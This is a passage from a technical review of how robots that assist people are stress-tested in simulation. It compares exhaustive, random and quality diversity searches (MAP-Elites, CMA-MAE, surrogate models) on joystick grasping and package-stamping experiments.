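| Parameters, ten values each | Scenarios | Time at the rate of Fontaine and Nikolaidis | Time at the fastest arm speed in Zhang and colleagues |
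|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 million | 33 hours | 90 seconds |
| 9 | 1 billion | 3.8 years | 25 hours |
| 12 | 1 trillion | 3,800 years | 2.8 years |
| 15 | 1,000 trillion | 3.8 million years | 2,800 years |

A kitchen with ten movable objects, each with two coordinates and a rotation, has 30 parameters, not counting any for the cook's actions. No foreseeable hardware will be able to simulate every combination in a grid over that many parameters.

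The benchmark speed is also a best case. The arm moved towards random positions in an otherwise empty scene, without a camera, a simulated person or a robot policy that had to infer anybody's goal. Contact between objects slows the simulation considerably. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the arm with 27 falling cubes, Genesis dropped from 11.1 million steps per second to about 22,000. At that speed, a billion ten-second rollouts would take 1.4 years. Isaac Lab, another of the simulators, ran the cubes at about 472,000 steps per second, which would cut the time to 25 days. Soft objects are slower still to simulate. *CRESSim-Neo* (2026) reports that one graphics card simulates 2.03 million steps per second for a cart balancing a pole and 8,860 for pushing a soft body. In *Space Robotics Bench* (2025), most locomotion and manipulation tasks level off at about 15,000 steps per second.

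Headline speeds are hard to compare. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) points out that some published figures cover only the simulation, while others include the time spent training the robot. *Isaac Lab* (2025) reports over 1.6 million frames per second for an arm opening a drawer, with training included, but on eight graphics cards. Simplified shapes also increase speed. *LocoMuJoCo* (2026) gives 340,000 steps per second for an older model of a humanoid robot with very simple collision shapes, compared with between about 1,100 and 14,300 for the humanoid's runs on an ordinary processor. A tester who needs to know whether a sleeve catches on a gripper can't use such simple shapes.

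Simulating a robot that acts on camera images means rendering those images, which usually takes more computing than the physics. In tests on a graphics card with 96 GB of memory, *Isaac Lab*'s most realistic camera ran out of memory with more than 48 copies in parallel. A less detailed camera scaled to several thousand.

Varying the scene can be awkward too. Simulators built on MuJoCo, a widely used physics engine, get much of their speed by running many copies of one scene. *mjlab* (2026) describes a system whose copies all share one scene description by default, though the user can vary individual properties such as friction. This suits the bottle task, where only positions change, much better than a survey of differently furnished kitchens. Isaac Lab and Genesis can run different scenes side by side.

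Simulation results also aren't always repeatable. Zhang and colleagues rolled a simulated ball into a stack of cubes many times from identical starting conditions, with all deliberate randomness switched off. In five of the seven simulators, the cubes ended up in different places, either between copies within a run or between repeated runs. Rounding errors depend on the order in which the processor adds numbers, and collisions amplify them. One rollout per grid point is therefore not enough to tell whether that scenario fails. A human model that involves chance has the same problem by design. With the cook who forgets the water one time in ten, the tester needs 29 rollouts of each scenario for a 95% chance of seeing a lapse, which increases the total time from 25 hours to a month.

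Faster hardware helps Monte Carlo testing far more than it helps grids. A 95% chance of seeing a one-in-a-million failure takes about three million rollouts. These would take four days on the setup that Fontaine and Nikolaidis used and under five minutes in the fastest arm simulation. For tasks that run well on a graphics processor, this speedup greatly weakens their warning that random sampling will miss failures in the tails of the distribution, which was fair when a search consisted of 10,000 scenarios.

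Tests that use the robot's complete software may not benefit at all. Webster and colleagues ran real control code in a conventional simulator, slightly slower than real time, and each handover took 69 seconds. At that rate, simulating a billion handovers on their laptop would take about 2,200 years.

### Why uniform sampling leaves gaps

Random testing has another weakness, which speed reduces but does not remove. A tester who knows nothing about real kitchens will probably sample every parameter uniformly, but the resulting scenarios are spread very unevenly across the properties the tester cares about. Fontaine and Nikolaidis call this behaviour space distortion.

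In their task, each of the five deviations in the user's path lies between −5 and 5 cm. They summarise them in a single measure of how far the user strays from the straight path:

$$m = \sqrt{d_1^2 + d_2^2 + d_3^2 + d_4^2 + d_5^2}.$$

The measure m runs from zero, for a perfect user, to about 11 cm. It is small only when all five deviations are small, and large only when all five are near their limits, so uniform sampling rarely produces either extreme. Almost three quarters of the simulated users have an m between 5 and 8 cm. The chance that m is below 1 cm is about one in 19,000, which is the volume of a five-dimensional ball of radius 1 cm divided by the volume of a five-dimensional cube with 10 cm sides. On average, a batch of 10,000 random scenarios will contain about 0.5 users with m below 1 cm and about four with m above 10 cm.

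Distances between objects behave similarly. The bottles stand in an area of 25 by 20 cm, so they can be up to 32 cm apart, but the average distance between two uniformly placed bottles is just under 12 cm. They are more than 28 cm apart only when they land in opposite corners, about eight times in 10,000. Nikolaidis similarly notes that in scenes with many objects, the average distance between them hardly varies from one random scene to the next. Values also cluster more tightly, relative to the possible range, as the number of parameters grows. With twenty deviations instead of five, m could be anything up to 22 cm but would typically be about 13 cm, give or take 1.3 cm.

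A grid has the same problem, because it is an evenly spaced version of a uniform sample. Ten evenly spaced values from −5 to 5 cm do not include zero. The nearest are about half a centimetre either side, so the smallest m in the billion-scenario grid is 1.2 cm. A tester who wanted to know whether the robot ever fails a nearly faultless user could run the whole grid and not find out. Eleven values would fix this particular gap but add 1.4 billion scenarios.

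How much the distortion matters depends on whether the tester wants to estimate the failure rate or examine extreme scenarios. People line bottles up along the back of a counter, and most users probably steer better than randomly generated inputs would, so a uniform sample gives the wrong failure rate unless the tester reweights the results. It would give the right rate if bottles in real homes were scattered uniformly, because widely separated pairs would then be rare there too. Uniform sampling also covers the extremes poorly. In the published experiments, 10,000 random scenarios left more than half of the combinations of measure values empty, though some of those may be impossible to fill.

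The tester can get an even spread of a simple measure by drawing its value first. For example, they can draw the distance between the bottles and then place the bottles to match, or draw m and then choose five deviations that produce it. This would have made random sampling a stronger baseline in those experiments. It does not work for measures that cannot be calculated before the rollout, such as whether the robot touches an obstacle or how long it moves towards the wrong bottle. To get an even spread of those, the tester has to learn from earlier rollouts which parameters produce which behaviour.

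### When to run everything

Exhaustive methods are still the right choice when the space is small. For the arm that drops the pot, a hundred values each of the pot's weight and the distance to the stove make 10,000 scenarios. Simulating them all takes 20 minutes at the old rate and shows the boundary between holding the pot and dropping it in fine detail. A grid like this also works well for examining scenarios close to a known failure, with the other parameters held fixed.

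When a task has too many parameters to test every combination of values, testers can instead cover every pair of values. For nine parameters with ten values each, a few hundred scenarios are enough. Such a set would include the forgetful cook with the distant stove, because that accident requires only two parameter values to coincide, but it could miss a failure that requires three.

Model checking suits the parts of a robot that have a finite number of states, such as the logic that decides when to release an object or what to do after an emergency stop. An error in this logic may depend on an unusual order of events that random tests seldom produce, as the handover tests showed. The developer still has to show that the code behaves like the model.

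Monte Carlo testing is a natural choice for a developer who wants to know how often the robot fails and has good data on where and with whom it will work. A factory that handles the same twelve parts at the same bench may have such data, but a company about to ship its first kitchen robot almost certainly doesn't. That company may also care less about the average failure rate than about which kinds of kitchens and cooks are likely to cause problems.

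## The case for targeted search: how a varied set of failures is built

A company that wants to know which kitchens and cooks cause trouble needs examples of failures, and it will find them sooner if it uses the result of each rollout to choose the next. The simplest way to do this is with an optimiser, a program that keeps adjusting the scenario parameters to raise the score on the objective. The scenarios it finds tend to be disappointing. Fontaine and Nikolaidis warn, for example, of a user who pushes the joystick the wrong way throughout. That scenario is unlikely, and it teaches the developers very little because no assistance could help someone who keeps steering away from what they want.

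A tester can rule this person out by limiting the parameters, as Fontaine and Nikolaidis did with the 5 cm limit on their simulated user's deviations. But the optimiser will return the next-worst case, and the tester may have to keep adding limits before finding anything interesting. The joystick task also has no single worst case, because every run that reaches the ten-second time limit gets the same score.

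The optimiser used for comparison was CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy). It draws a batch of scenarios from a normal distribution over the parameters, simulates them and ranks them by the objective. It then moves the centre of the distribution towards the best scenarios and stretches it in the directions that raised the score. After many rounds, the distribution usually narrows to one kind of scenario. An optimiser is supposed to do this, but it leaves the tester with hundreds of versions of the same failure.

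### Keeping the worst scenario of each kind

*Quality diversity* algorithms return many good solutions that differ along chosen measures. The tester divides the range of each measure into intervals, which gives a grid of cells called the *archive*. Each cell keeps the highest-scoring scenario found for it, known as its elite. *Coverage* is the share of cells that contain a scenario. The *QD-score* is the sum of the objective values in the archive,

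$$\text{QD-score} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\theta_i, \phi_i),$$

where N is the number of cells, (θᵢ, φᵢ) is the scenario in cell i, and an empty cell counts as zero. The score rises when the search fills a new cell and when it finds a worse failure for an old one.

MAP-Elites, the algorithm that Fontaine and Nikolaidis adopted, is short enough to give in full:

1. Draw some scenarios at random (100 in the joystick experiment) and simulate them.
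2. For each one, calculate the objective and the measures. The measures determine its cell.
3. Store the scenario if the cell is empty or if the scenario scores higher than the elite. Otherwise discard it.
4. Pick a stored scenario at random, change each of its parameters by a small random amount, simulate the result and return to step 2.

Suppose that the archive has only nine cells. One measure is the distance between two bottles, in the intervals under 10 cm, 10 to 20 cm and over 20 cm. The other is the user's deviation from the straight path, m in the previous section, in the intervals under 4 cm, 4 to 8 cm and over 8 cm. The objective is the time taken, up to ten seconds. A run with invented numbers might begin like this:

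| Scenario | Origin | Distance | Deviation | Time | What happens | Cells filled | QD-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | random | 12 cm | 6.0 cm | 5.0 s | fills an empty cell | 1 | 5.0 |
| B | random | 15 cm | 7.0 cm | 6.0 s | replaces A | 1 | 6.0 |
| C | random | 8 cm | 4.3 cm | 7.0 s | fills an empty cell | 2 | 13.0 |
| D | change to C | 7.5 cm | 3.8 cm | 6.5 s | fills an empty cell | 3 | 19.5 |
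| E | change to B | 14.5 cm | 7.3 cm | 5.5 s | loses to B | 3 | 19.5 |
| F | change to D | 7 cm | 3.6 cm | 10.0 s | replaces D | 3 | 23.0 |

After six simulations, coverage is three of nine cells, or 33%. Scenario D is less severe than C, so an optimiser that selected only for severity would not have kept it. MAP-Elites kept it because no earlier scenario had such an accurate user, and a small change to it then produced a time-out. Researchers call scenarios like D stepping stones.

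The procedure assumes that a scenario gets the same score every time. If a simulated cook forgets the pot one time in ten, one unlucky rollout can put a kitchen in an archive cell even though it is no worse than its neighbours. Fontaine and Nikolaidis avoided the problem by using a simulated user without randomness. For other cases, they suggest averaging several rollouts, or starting with few rollouts per scenario and adding more as the archive improves.

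### Ten thousand joystick scenarios

The main experiment used the joystick task from the earlier sections, with completion time as the objective. Fontaine and Nikolaidis chose three measures and divided each into intervals: the distance from the user's bottle to the nearest other bottle (25 intervals), the user's deviation (100) and the user's rationality (101). To measure rationality, they started with a set of candidate values of β between 0 and 1,000, updated the probability of each at the start of the path and at every waypoint, and took the most probable value at the end.

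They compared MAP-Elites with CMA-ES and with random search, which drew every parameter uniformly. They ran each algorithm for five trials of 10,000 scenarios in each of three conditions. With distance and rationality as the measures, MAP-Elites covered 62.8% of the archive, CMA-ES 24.8% and random search 22.3%. The table gives coverage for all three conditions, with the QD-score in brackets.

| Algorithm | Distance and rationality, two bottles | Distance and deviation, two bottles | Distance and deviation, three bottles |
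|---|---|---|---|
| MAP-Elites | 62.8% (10,128) | 63.0% (11,216) | 57.4% (11,204) |
| CMA-ES | 24.8% (4,540) | 38.9% (7,422) | 34.5% (7,265) |
| Random search | 22.3% (3,464) | 48.4% (7,782) | 41.9% (7,586) |

MAP-Elites did better on both measures in every condition, and all the differences were statistically significant. Random search suffered from the behaviour space distortion described in the previous section. CMA-ES covered less of the behaviour space than random search in two of the three conditions, because it concentrated on regions with slow runs.

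A high QD-score does not necessarily mean many failures, because a filled cell can hold a successful scenario. An archive of 2,000 five-second successes would have a QD-score of 10,000, close to the real MAP-Elites results. Dividing the score by the number of filled cells gives the average time of the stored scenarios. With two bottles and deviation as the second measure, this is about 7.1 seconds for MAP-Elites, 7.6 for CMA-ES and 6.4 for random search, and the order is the same in the other conditions. MAP-Elites therefore filled more cells, while the scenarios that CMA-ES found were slower on average.

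No algorithm could fill every cell. For example, two bottles can't stand in the same place, so the cells for the smallest distances must stay empty. Rationality has no natural upper limit, and many scenarios fell in its top interval.

The archives are most useful as maps of how the robot performs under different conditions. When the bottles were far apart and the user was accurate, the robot finished quickly. When the user strayed a lot, the robot sometimes went to the wrong bottle, as expected of a system that infers the goal from the user's movements. These maps begin to show how noisy a person's inputs can be before the robot fails. In an archive from a later experiment on a similar task, Nikolaidis observed no time-outs once the average distance between objects passed a certain value, however noisy the user was. This is evidence of a safe region but not proof, because the archive can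 only show failures that the search has found.

### One bottle behind another

Surprisingly, some cells for nearly perfect users also contained time-outs. When Fontaine and Nikolaidis replayed these scenarios, they found a case where one bottle stands close behind the other, as seen from the robot. The user wants the far bottle and steers almost straight towards it. The gripper reaches the near bottle on the way and stops there, although the user keeps steering towards the far one.

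They traced the problem to two features that cause trouble only in combination. One is the cost function, the robot's formula for what the user is trying to minimise. In the public code for hindsight optimisation, the cost for a bottle is constant while the gripper is far from it. Within a fixed distance, the cost is lower and falls linearly as the gripper approaches. When the gripper comes close to the near bottle, the cost for that bottle is therefore much lower than for the far one, and the robot infers with near certainty that the user wants it. The linear part is included because it can help the user line up the gripper with an object.

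The other feature is that the simulated user pushes more gently near each waypoint. The code adds the joystick command to the robot's assistance, so a hard push would outweigh the assistance. But suppose the gripper is 3 cm short of the waypoint, so the user pushes forwards at 3 cm per second, and the robot's assistance is 3 cm per second backwards. The two cancel out, so the gripper stays 3 cm away and the push never grows.

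Fontaine and Nikolaidis confirmed that the gripper came free if the user pushed as hard as possible. They conclude that a real user would always reach the bottle eventually, but would have to "fight" the robot. The failure is therefore less serious than a time-out suggests, since users in the pilot trials did push hard when the robot went wrong. The cost function is still a flaw in published code, and it makes the user work against the assistance.

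They tested a fix that removed the linear term from the cost function. The robot then reached the right bottle in the column scenario and in one where an inaccurate user had previously drawn it to the wrong bottle. For a permanent design, they suggest the milder change of making the distance at which the linear part begins proportional to the gap between the objects. They also propose penalising actions that make the robot very sure of one goal, or always leaving some probability that the user has changed their mind.

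Random search would have had difficulty finding the column. In 10,000 uniform samples, only about 17 users have a deviation below 2 cm, and few of those would face two bottles in a column. A tester who thought to test perfect users could have set all five displacements to zero and tried ten values for each of the four bottle coordinates. Those scenarios, also 10,000 in total, would very probably have exposed the failure. The advantage of MAP-Elites was that it found the failure without anyone first having to think of testing perfect users.

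### Steering around an obstacle

Fontaine and Nikolaidis also used MAP-Elites to compare hindsight optimisation with linear policy blending. They placed one bottle on the table with an obstacle between it and the robot, so neither method could fail by choosing the wrong bottle. The search varied the sideways positions of the bottle and the obstacle, plus the five displacements of the user's path. The measures were the sideways distance between the two objects, the user's deviation, and whether the gripper hit the obstacle. The time limit was 15 seconds. With only one goal, the robot's confidence is always 1, which makes aggressive blending identical to hindsight optimisation, so they tested the timid version. It gives the robot's command a weight of 0.6 and the user's 0.4.

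Fontaine and Nikolaidis generated 20,000 scenarios with a single run of MAP-Elites. Coverage, the share of cells filled, was 69% for blending and 47% for hindsight optimisation. Higher coverage is worse here because half of the cells were reserved for collisions, so a robot that never hit anything could fill at most 50%. Hindsight optimisation filled almost none of the collision cells, and Fontaine and Nikolaidis attributed the few collisions that did occur to occasional lags in the simulator's velocity commands.

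Blending caused collisions even with nearly perfect users. Suppose the user steers around the obstacle to the left at 5 cm per second while the robot plans to pass it on the right at the same speed. Either path alone is safe, but the blend moves right at 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 5 = 1 cm per second, which may be too slow to clear the obstacle. Trautman had predicted this kind of failure on theoretical grounds. When the bottle and the obstacle were far enough apart sideways, the robot could take a nearly straight path, and only very noisy users caused collisions.

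This result is good evidence against blending near obstacles, but weaker evidence for hindsight optimisation. In this experiment, the robot's own plan alone determined its motion under hindsight optimisation, and the robot knew the goal for certain, so an inaccurate user could not steer it into anything. A kitchen counter with several bottles and an obstacle would be a harder test. Hindsight optimisation also sometimes failed when the bottle was exactly behind the obstacle, with the arm moving back and forth between grasping and retreating until time ran out.

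Runs without a collision took 7.95 seconds on average with blending and 6.70 with hindsight optimisation. These are averages over the slowest scenario found in each cell, so they don't show how long a typical user would need. Blending also took longer in an earlier experiment with people.

### Searching in a promising direction

MAP-Elites changes its stored scenarios in random directions, although some directions lead to empty cells and others to cells already full of time-outs. Fontaine, Togelius and colleagues (2019), in *Covariance Matrix Adaptation for the Rapid Illumination of Behavior Space*, combined the archive with CMA-ES to make the changes less random. Their algorithm, CMA-ME, draws batches of solutions from an adjustable cloud, as CMA-ES does, but ranks them by how much each one improves the archive. The improvement is

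$$\Delta = f(\theta') - f_A(\theta'),$$

where θ′ stands for all the parameters of the new scenario and f_A is the score of the elite in its cell, or zero if the cell is empty. In the small archive above, scenario F scored 10 and replaced one that scored 6.5, an improvement of 3.5. A six-second run in an empty cell would have been an improvement of 6, so the cloud would have moved towards that cell instead. (The original version puts every scenario that opens a new cell ahead of every scenario that improves an old one.) If a batch improves nothing, the search restarts from a random elite.

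Fontaine and colleagues tested CMA-ME on standard mathematical functions, where it nearly doubled the coverage of MAP-Elites, and on strategies for the card game *Hearthstone*, where it more than doubled the QD-score. The advantage depended on the size of the cells. In *Covariance Matrix Adaptation MAP-Annealing*, Fontaine and Nikolaidis (2022) report that CMA-ME beat MAP-Elites on one of these functions with a 500 by 500 grid but lost to it with a 100 by 100 grid, which has larger cells.

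They also found that CMA-ME leaves good regions too early. Suppose it finds five scenarios in a row that score 100 and fall in the same cell. The first is an improvement of 100 over an empty cell, but the other four are improvements of zero, so the search moves away at once, even if searching nearby a little longer would have uncovered a rare and more serious failure.

Their replacement, CMA-MAE, gives each cell a threshold t that rises gradually. It measures improvement against the threshold instead of the elite's score. When a scenario with score f beats the threshold, the algorithm updates it:

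$$t \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,t + \alpha f.$$

The learning rate α lies between 0 and 1. With α = 0.5 and a starting threshold of zero, the five scenarios meet thresholds of 0, 50, 75, 87.5 and 93.75, so their improvements are 100, 50, 25, 12.5 and 6.25. Because the improvements shrink gradually, the search stays in the region for a while before moving elsewhere. The algorithm reduces to CMA-ES when α = 0, since the threshold never moves, and behaves like CMA-ME when α = 1. Because the threshold lags behind the best score, a scenario can enter a cell even if it is less severe than an earlier one, so the experimenters kept a separate record of the best scenario for each cell.

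The gradual threshold is important for robot tests because all time-outs have the same score, which is 10 in the joystick task. Once CMA-ME has put a time-out in each cell of a region, further time-outs there count as zero improvement. The ranking then gives no information about where to search next, and the search can only restart. With CMA-MAE and α = 0.1, a cell that has received ten time-outs has a threshold of about 6.5, so another time-out improves on it by 3.5. A cell that has received only two has a threshold of 1.9, so the next time-out improves on it by 8.1. The search therefore moves towards the less visited cell, where the robot may be failing for a different reason. Fontaine and Nikolaidis prove that when all scores are equal and α is strictly between 0 and 1, CMA-MAE always moves towards the cells it has visited least.

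On a benchmark function that is flat over most of its range, CMA-MAE covered 79% of the archive, compared with 47% for MAP-Elites and 35% for CMA-ME. Coverage changed little for learning rates between 0.001 and 0.1. On an easier task, in which a jointed arm must reach as many positions as possible, CMA-MAE covered 79%, MAP-Elites 74% and CMA-ME 76%, where the maximum possible was about 80%. None of these benchmarks includes a simulated person, so they are better evidence for the reasoning about flat scores than for the size of the gain in a kitchen.

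Zhao and colleagues met the same difficulty in 2026 when they searched for environments in which vision-language-action models fail. They ran each environment four times, so the failure rate could take only a few values and ties were common. They used the CMA-MAE threshold to break the ties. On two of the three models, plain CMA-ES found about as many usable failures as their method, but the failures it found clustered around a few configurations. On the third model, the hardest to break, their method also found more failures. The method is limited as a stress test because it gives a score of zero to any environment in which all four runs failed, and a tester would normally want to see those environments first. Zhao and colleagues chose this scoring because they wanted examples of success to train on.

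Other recent work has changed different parts of the algorithm. *Multi-Objective Covariance Matrix Adaptation MAP-Annealing* (Zhao, 2025) extended CMA-MAE to several objectives at once, such as the difficulty and realism of a game map. A robot tester could use this to search for both delay and dangerous closeness to the person without adding them into one score. Calamita, Mendicini and colleagues (2026, *From Admission to Retention*) tried to improve on choosing at random which stored solution to change next. They looked for signals that predict which solutions will have lasting descendants in the archive, and favoured those solutions. A moderate preference did no better than random choice, and a strong one lowered the QD-score.

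### Choosing the measures

The main objection to all these algorithms is that the tester must choose the measures before the search begins, and may omit the one that matters. In the joystick experiment, Fontaine and Nikolaidis measured how far apart the bottles were, but the surprising failure depended on whether the bottles stood in a column. They acknowledge that choosing measures is an important challenge, and reply that testing can proceed in rounds. The tester starts with some plausible measures, examines the failures, uses them to define new measures and searches again. After the joystick experiment, the next round would include a measure of how closely the bottles line up.

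The reply is reasonable, and their experiment supports it, since they found the column without measuring for it. Leaving out a measure is less serious than leaving out a parameter. The search could produce a column because the bottles' positions were parameters, but if the human model never forgets, the search could not produce a forgetful cook, whatever measures were chosen.

However, the reply depends on the unexpected failure getting into the archive. Each cell keeps one scenario, which MAP-Elites replaces only with a higher-scoring one, and no scenario can score higher than a time-out. If the robot also failed for an unrelated reason when a bottle stood near the edge of the table, and both failures fell in the same cell, the archive would keep whichever was found first. The tester would examine that failure, fix its cause and might find the other only in the next round, or not at all.

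Including more measures from the start would separate such failures, but the grid grows quickly. The archive for distance and deviation has 2,500 cells. Adding alignment in 25 intervals would make 62,500, and a search with 10,000 scenarios could fill at most 16% of them. Using fewer, larger cells creates a different problem. *Discount Model Search for Quality Diversity Optimization in High-Dimensional Measure Spaces* (Tjanaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates it with CMA-MAE. When there are many measures and a fixed number of cells, each cell is so large that most of a batch lands in the same few. Solutions in the same cell are compared with the same threshold, so the ranking no longer shows which direction leads to new cells. With ten measures, batches of 540 solutions eventually reached only about 30 different cells.

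To fix this, they replace the separate thresholds with a neural network that estimates a threshold for any combination of measure values, so even similar combinations get slightly different thresholds. This raised coverage from 81% to 96% on a benchmark with two measures, and from 7% to 89% with ten measures.

Hedayatian and Nikolaidis (2025), in *Soft Quality-Diversity Optimization*, remove the grid altogether. In their approach, Soft QD, each solution "illuminates" the space around its measure values, brightly if its score is high and more faintly with distance. The aim is to light up as much of the space as possible. Their algorithm, SQUAD, maximises an approximation of the total light,

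$$\sum_{n} f_n \;-\; \sum_{i<j} \sqrt{f_i f_j}\; e^{-\lVert m_i - m_j\rVert^2/\gamma^2},$$

where mᵢ holds the measure values of solution i and γ sets how far apart two solutions must be to count as different. Two time-outs that score 10 each and have identical measures are worth 20 − 10 = 10, the same as one. If they are far apart, the penalty vanishes and they are worth 20. *Quality-Diversity Optimization as Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) shares the underlying complaint that sharp cell boundaries can suit a continuous space badly.

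On a benchmark with four measures, SQUAD did slightly worse than the best grid-based algorithms. With sixteen measures it did better, although its lead over the next-best algorithm on QD-score was not statistically significant. SQUAD is hard to use for robot testing because it needs gradients, which describe how the score and the measures respond to a tiny change in each parameter. Nikolaidis notes that gradients are typically unavailable when agents interact with an environment in a simulator. One way around this is to train a neural network to predict the simulator's results and take the gradients from the network.

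These methods make it easier to use many measures, but someone still has to specify them. Tjanaka and colleagues call designing measures tedious and unintuitive, and let the user supply examples instead. In one test, they gave the algorithm 10,000 photographs of landscapes and asked for a picture of a hiker to suit each. It filled 377 of the 10,000 cells. A robot tester might use photographs of real kitchens in the same way, but that result suggests it would be hard.

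Another option is to derive the measures from the system under test. *AutoQD* (2025), also by Hedayatian and Nikolaidis, aims to discover varied behaviours automatically. Zhao and colleagues compress the activations of the robot's neural network at the start of each run into two numbers, which serve as the measures. Two environments that look alike to a person but produce different activations can then occupy different cells. The compression discards about half of the variation, and Zhao and colleagues suggest Soft QD as a way to avoid this loss.

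Automatic measures reduce the risk that a tester's blind spot shapes the search, but they produce a map whose axes have no plain meaning. The tester can't read from it how noisy a user may be or how close together two bottles may stand. To get a readable map as well, a tester could search with automatic measures, keep every rollout instead of only the elites, and sort the rollouts afterwards by distance, deviation or alignment, which takes almost no computation.

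## Searching longer tasks and more complex scenes

Running 10,000 simulations is practical when each covers ten seconds of joystick control. But in the task where a person labels three packages while a robot arm stamps them, one simulation takes a couple of minutes, so running 10,000 one after another would take about two weeks.

Another difficulty with richer scenes is that most randomly generated ones are impossible. Nikolaidis notes that random sampling might put the pot where the robot can't reach it. In the packaging task, the simulation can't run unless every package lies in a part of an L-shaped table that both the person and the robot can reach, and no two packages overlap. Random kitchens are much less likely to be valid. Researchers often use a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which a kitchen is a grid of 150 tiles, each one of eight types. Exactly one tile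 must hold the robot and one the person. If every tile is chosen at random, the chance of that is about one in 10¹⁶, before considering whether either cook can get to the stove.

### Letting a neural network screen the scenarios

Bhatt and colleagues reduce the number of simulations with a *surrogate model*, a neural network that predicts the outcome of a scenario without running the simulator. They call the basic version of their method SAS, for surrogate assisted scenario generation. An inner loop searches the network's predictions, and an outer loop simulates some of the results:

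1. Start with an untrained network and an empty main archive.
2. Create a temporary archive and fill it with CMA-MAE, the quality diversity algorithm with gradually rising thresholds, using the network's predictions in place of simulated results.
3. Pick scenarios from the temporary archive, correct any that are impossible, and simulate them.
4. Add the simulated results to the main archive and to the network's training data.
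5. Retrain the network, discard the temporary archive and return to step 2, until the simulation budget runs out.

The early predictions are poor, but the procedure tends to correct them. Suppose the network predicts that one arrangement of packages will take 95 seconds, but it takes 40 in the simulator. The arrangement enters the training data with its true time, so the retrained network is less likely to repeat the mistake. Nikolaidis found it important to empty the temporary archive each time. Successive versions of the network lead the search to different cells of the main archive, and together they fill it densely.

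The main archive holds only simulated scenarios, so a wrong prediction can't add a false failure to it. But if the network predicts a quick finish for an arrangement that would delay the robot, the search may never simulate that arrangement and so may miss a real failure.

The network first predicts two *occupancy grids*, which are maps of 32 by 32 squares showing where the robot and the person will spend their time. It then uses these maps and the scenario parameters to predict the completion time and the measures. If both maps are dense around the same package, for example, the person and the robot will probably get in each other's way. The simulator supplies the true maps for training, so each simulation gives the network about 2,000 numbers to learn from instead of three. Nikolaidis reports that predicting such maps was essential for good performance in earlier experiments with games.

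The predictions remain rough after training. In the packaging task, predicted completion times were off by an average of 3.2 to 3.5 seconds, in runs of up to 100 seconds. Only 2 to 4% of scenarios landed in the exact archive cell the network predicted. In an archive of 27 by 65 cells, the average error was 10 or 11 grid steps, whereas two randomly chosen cells would be about 31 steps apart. This was accurate enough because the network is only used to suggest a varied batch of promising scenarios.

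SAS treats the network as a black box that it can only query. The second version of the method, DSAS (the D stands for "differentiable"), also takes the network's gradients, the slopes of its predictions, and uses them to construct new scenarios:

$$\theta' = \theta + c_0 \nabla f + c_1 \nabla m_1 + c_2 \nabla m_2.$$

Here θ holds all the parameters of the current scenario, f is the predicted completion time, and m₁ and m₂ are the predicted measures. A large c₀ shifts the packages in whatever way should add the most delay, and a large c₁ might move them further apart. The search only has to find good combinations of the three coefficients, however many parameters the scenario has. However, both the network's predictions and their slopes now have to be roughly accurate.

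### The packaging experiment

In the packaging task, each package needs its own label, so the simulated person picks up a label and heads for the matching package whatever the robot does. The robot uses one stamp for all three packages and can switch targets on the way. It estimates which package the person is heading for and moves towards the nearest other package it hasn't stamped. If the estimate is uncertain, the robot takes a weighted average of the possible moves, as in hindsight optimisation for the joystick task.

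Bhatt and colleagues compared five algorithms in three settings, with completion time as the objective. One setting was the joystick task with two bottles, and the other two were versions of the packaging task in which only the positions of the three packages varied between scenarios. In "collaboration I", the measures were the smallest distance between packages and the highest probability the robot assigned to a wrong goal. In "collaboration II", they were the length of the robot's path and the time the person and the robot spent waiting for each other. Each algorithm had 10,000 simulations per trial. SAS and DSAS had five trials each and the others had ten, because graphics processors were scarce. The table gives the average QD-scores.

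| Algorithm | Joystick task | Collaboration I | Collaboration II |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSAS | 21,400 | 106,875 | 19,262 |
| SAS | 21,043 | 112,962 | 18,734 |
| CMA-MAE | 17,972 | 87,400 | 15,612 |
| MAP-Elites | 11,758 | 67,731 | 18,435 |
| Random search | 9,647 | 62,377 | 13,856 |

Scores can't be compared across columns, because archive sizes and run lengths differ. If every cell held a time-out, the scores would total 25,000, 175,500 and 100,000. The best results reached 86%, 64% and 19% of those totals, though many cells are probably impossible to fill.

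In the joystick task and collaboration I, both surrogate methods did significantly better than the other three algorithms. They also found failures in the joystick task when the user was nearly perfect and the bottles were far apart, where MAP-Elites had found none. A tester with only the MAP-Elites archive might have concluded that this combination was safe.

The surrogate methods did less well in Collaboration II, where they beat CMA-MAE and random search but did not beat MAP-Elites by a statistically significant margin. Bhatt and colleagues explain that MAP-Elites makes small random changes, and small random shifts of the packages easily produce robot paths of different lengths.

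Gradients did not consistently help either. DSAS beat SAS in the joystick task, SAS beat DSAS in collaboration I, and the difference in collaboration II was not significant. Bhatt and colleagues conjecture that gradients help more when there are more parameters, since the joystick task has nine and the packaging task has six, but two tasks are too few to test this.

Bhatt and colleagues also repeated collaboration I with two more scenario parameters, the person's speed and rationality. CMA-MAE, which uses no surrogate, scored 120,687, almost the same as SAS (120,790) and well above DSAS (106,573). They suggest that changing the person's behaviour alters the outcome much more than shifting a package does, which makes the outcome harder to predict. If so, surrogates may help least when testers vary the person. That would be worrying for tests of human-robot interaction, because the person is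 the part of the scenario that developers know least about.

### When a surrogate saves time

Running and retraining the network also takes time. In the packaging task, the surrogate methods reached high scores in less time and with fewer simulations than the baselines. In the joystick task, they also needed fewer simulations but took longer to reach the same score. Bhatt and colleagues therefore recommend surrogates only for tasks that are slow to simulate. With the faster simulators described earlier, fewer tasks meet that condition. If a graphics processor could run thousands of copies of a packaging task at once, the network might take longer than the simulations.

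Later work has concentrated on cases where few runs are available. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) uses a surrogate and, on one set of robot tasks, is limited to 70 samples, ten of them random and the rest chosen in batches of three. *DreamTest* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) allows each method 50 simulator runs to confirm the failures it predicts. Its surrogate learns from a reinforcement learning agent's training log to predict, step by step, the agent's observations, its actions and when the episode will end. For a new scenario, the surrogate generates several imagined episodes and averages their predictions of failure.

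The best search with this surrogate found an average of 14.5 new failures in parking a car, 21.5 in keeping a humanoid upright and 12.2 in driving around a track. The best searches with older surrogates, which predict the outcome directly from the scenario parameters, found 11.2, 17.6 and 6.8. The difference for the humanoid was not statistically significant. None of the tasks includes a simulated person. A robot that plans its movements, like the stamping arm, also has no training log for the surrogate to learn from.

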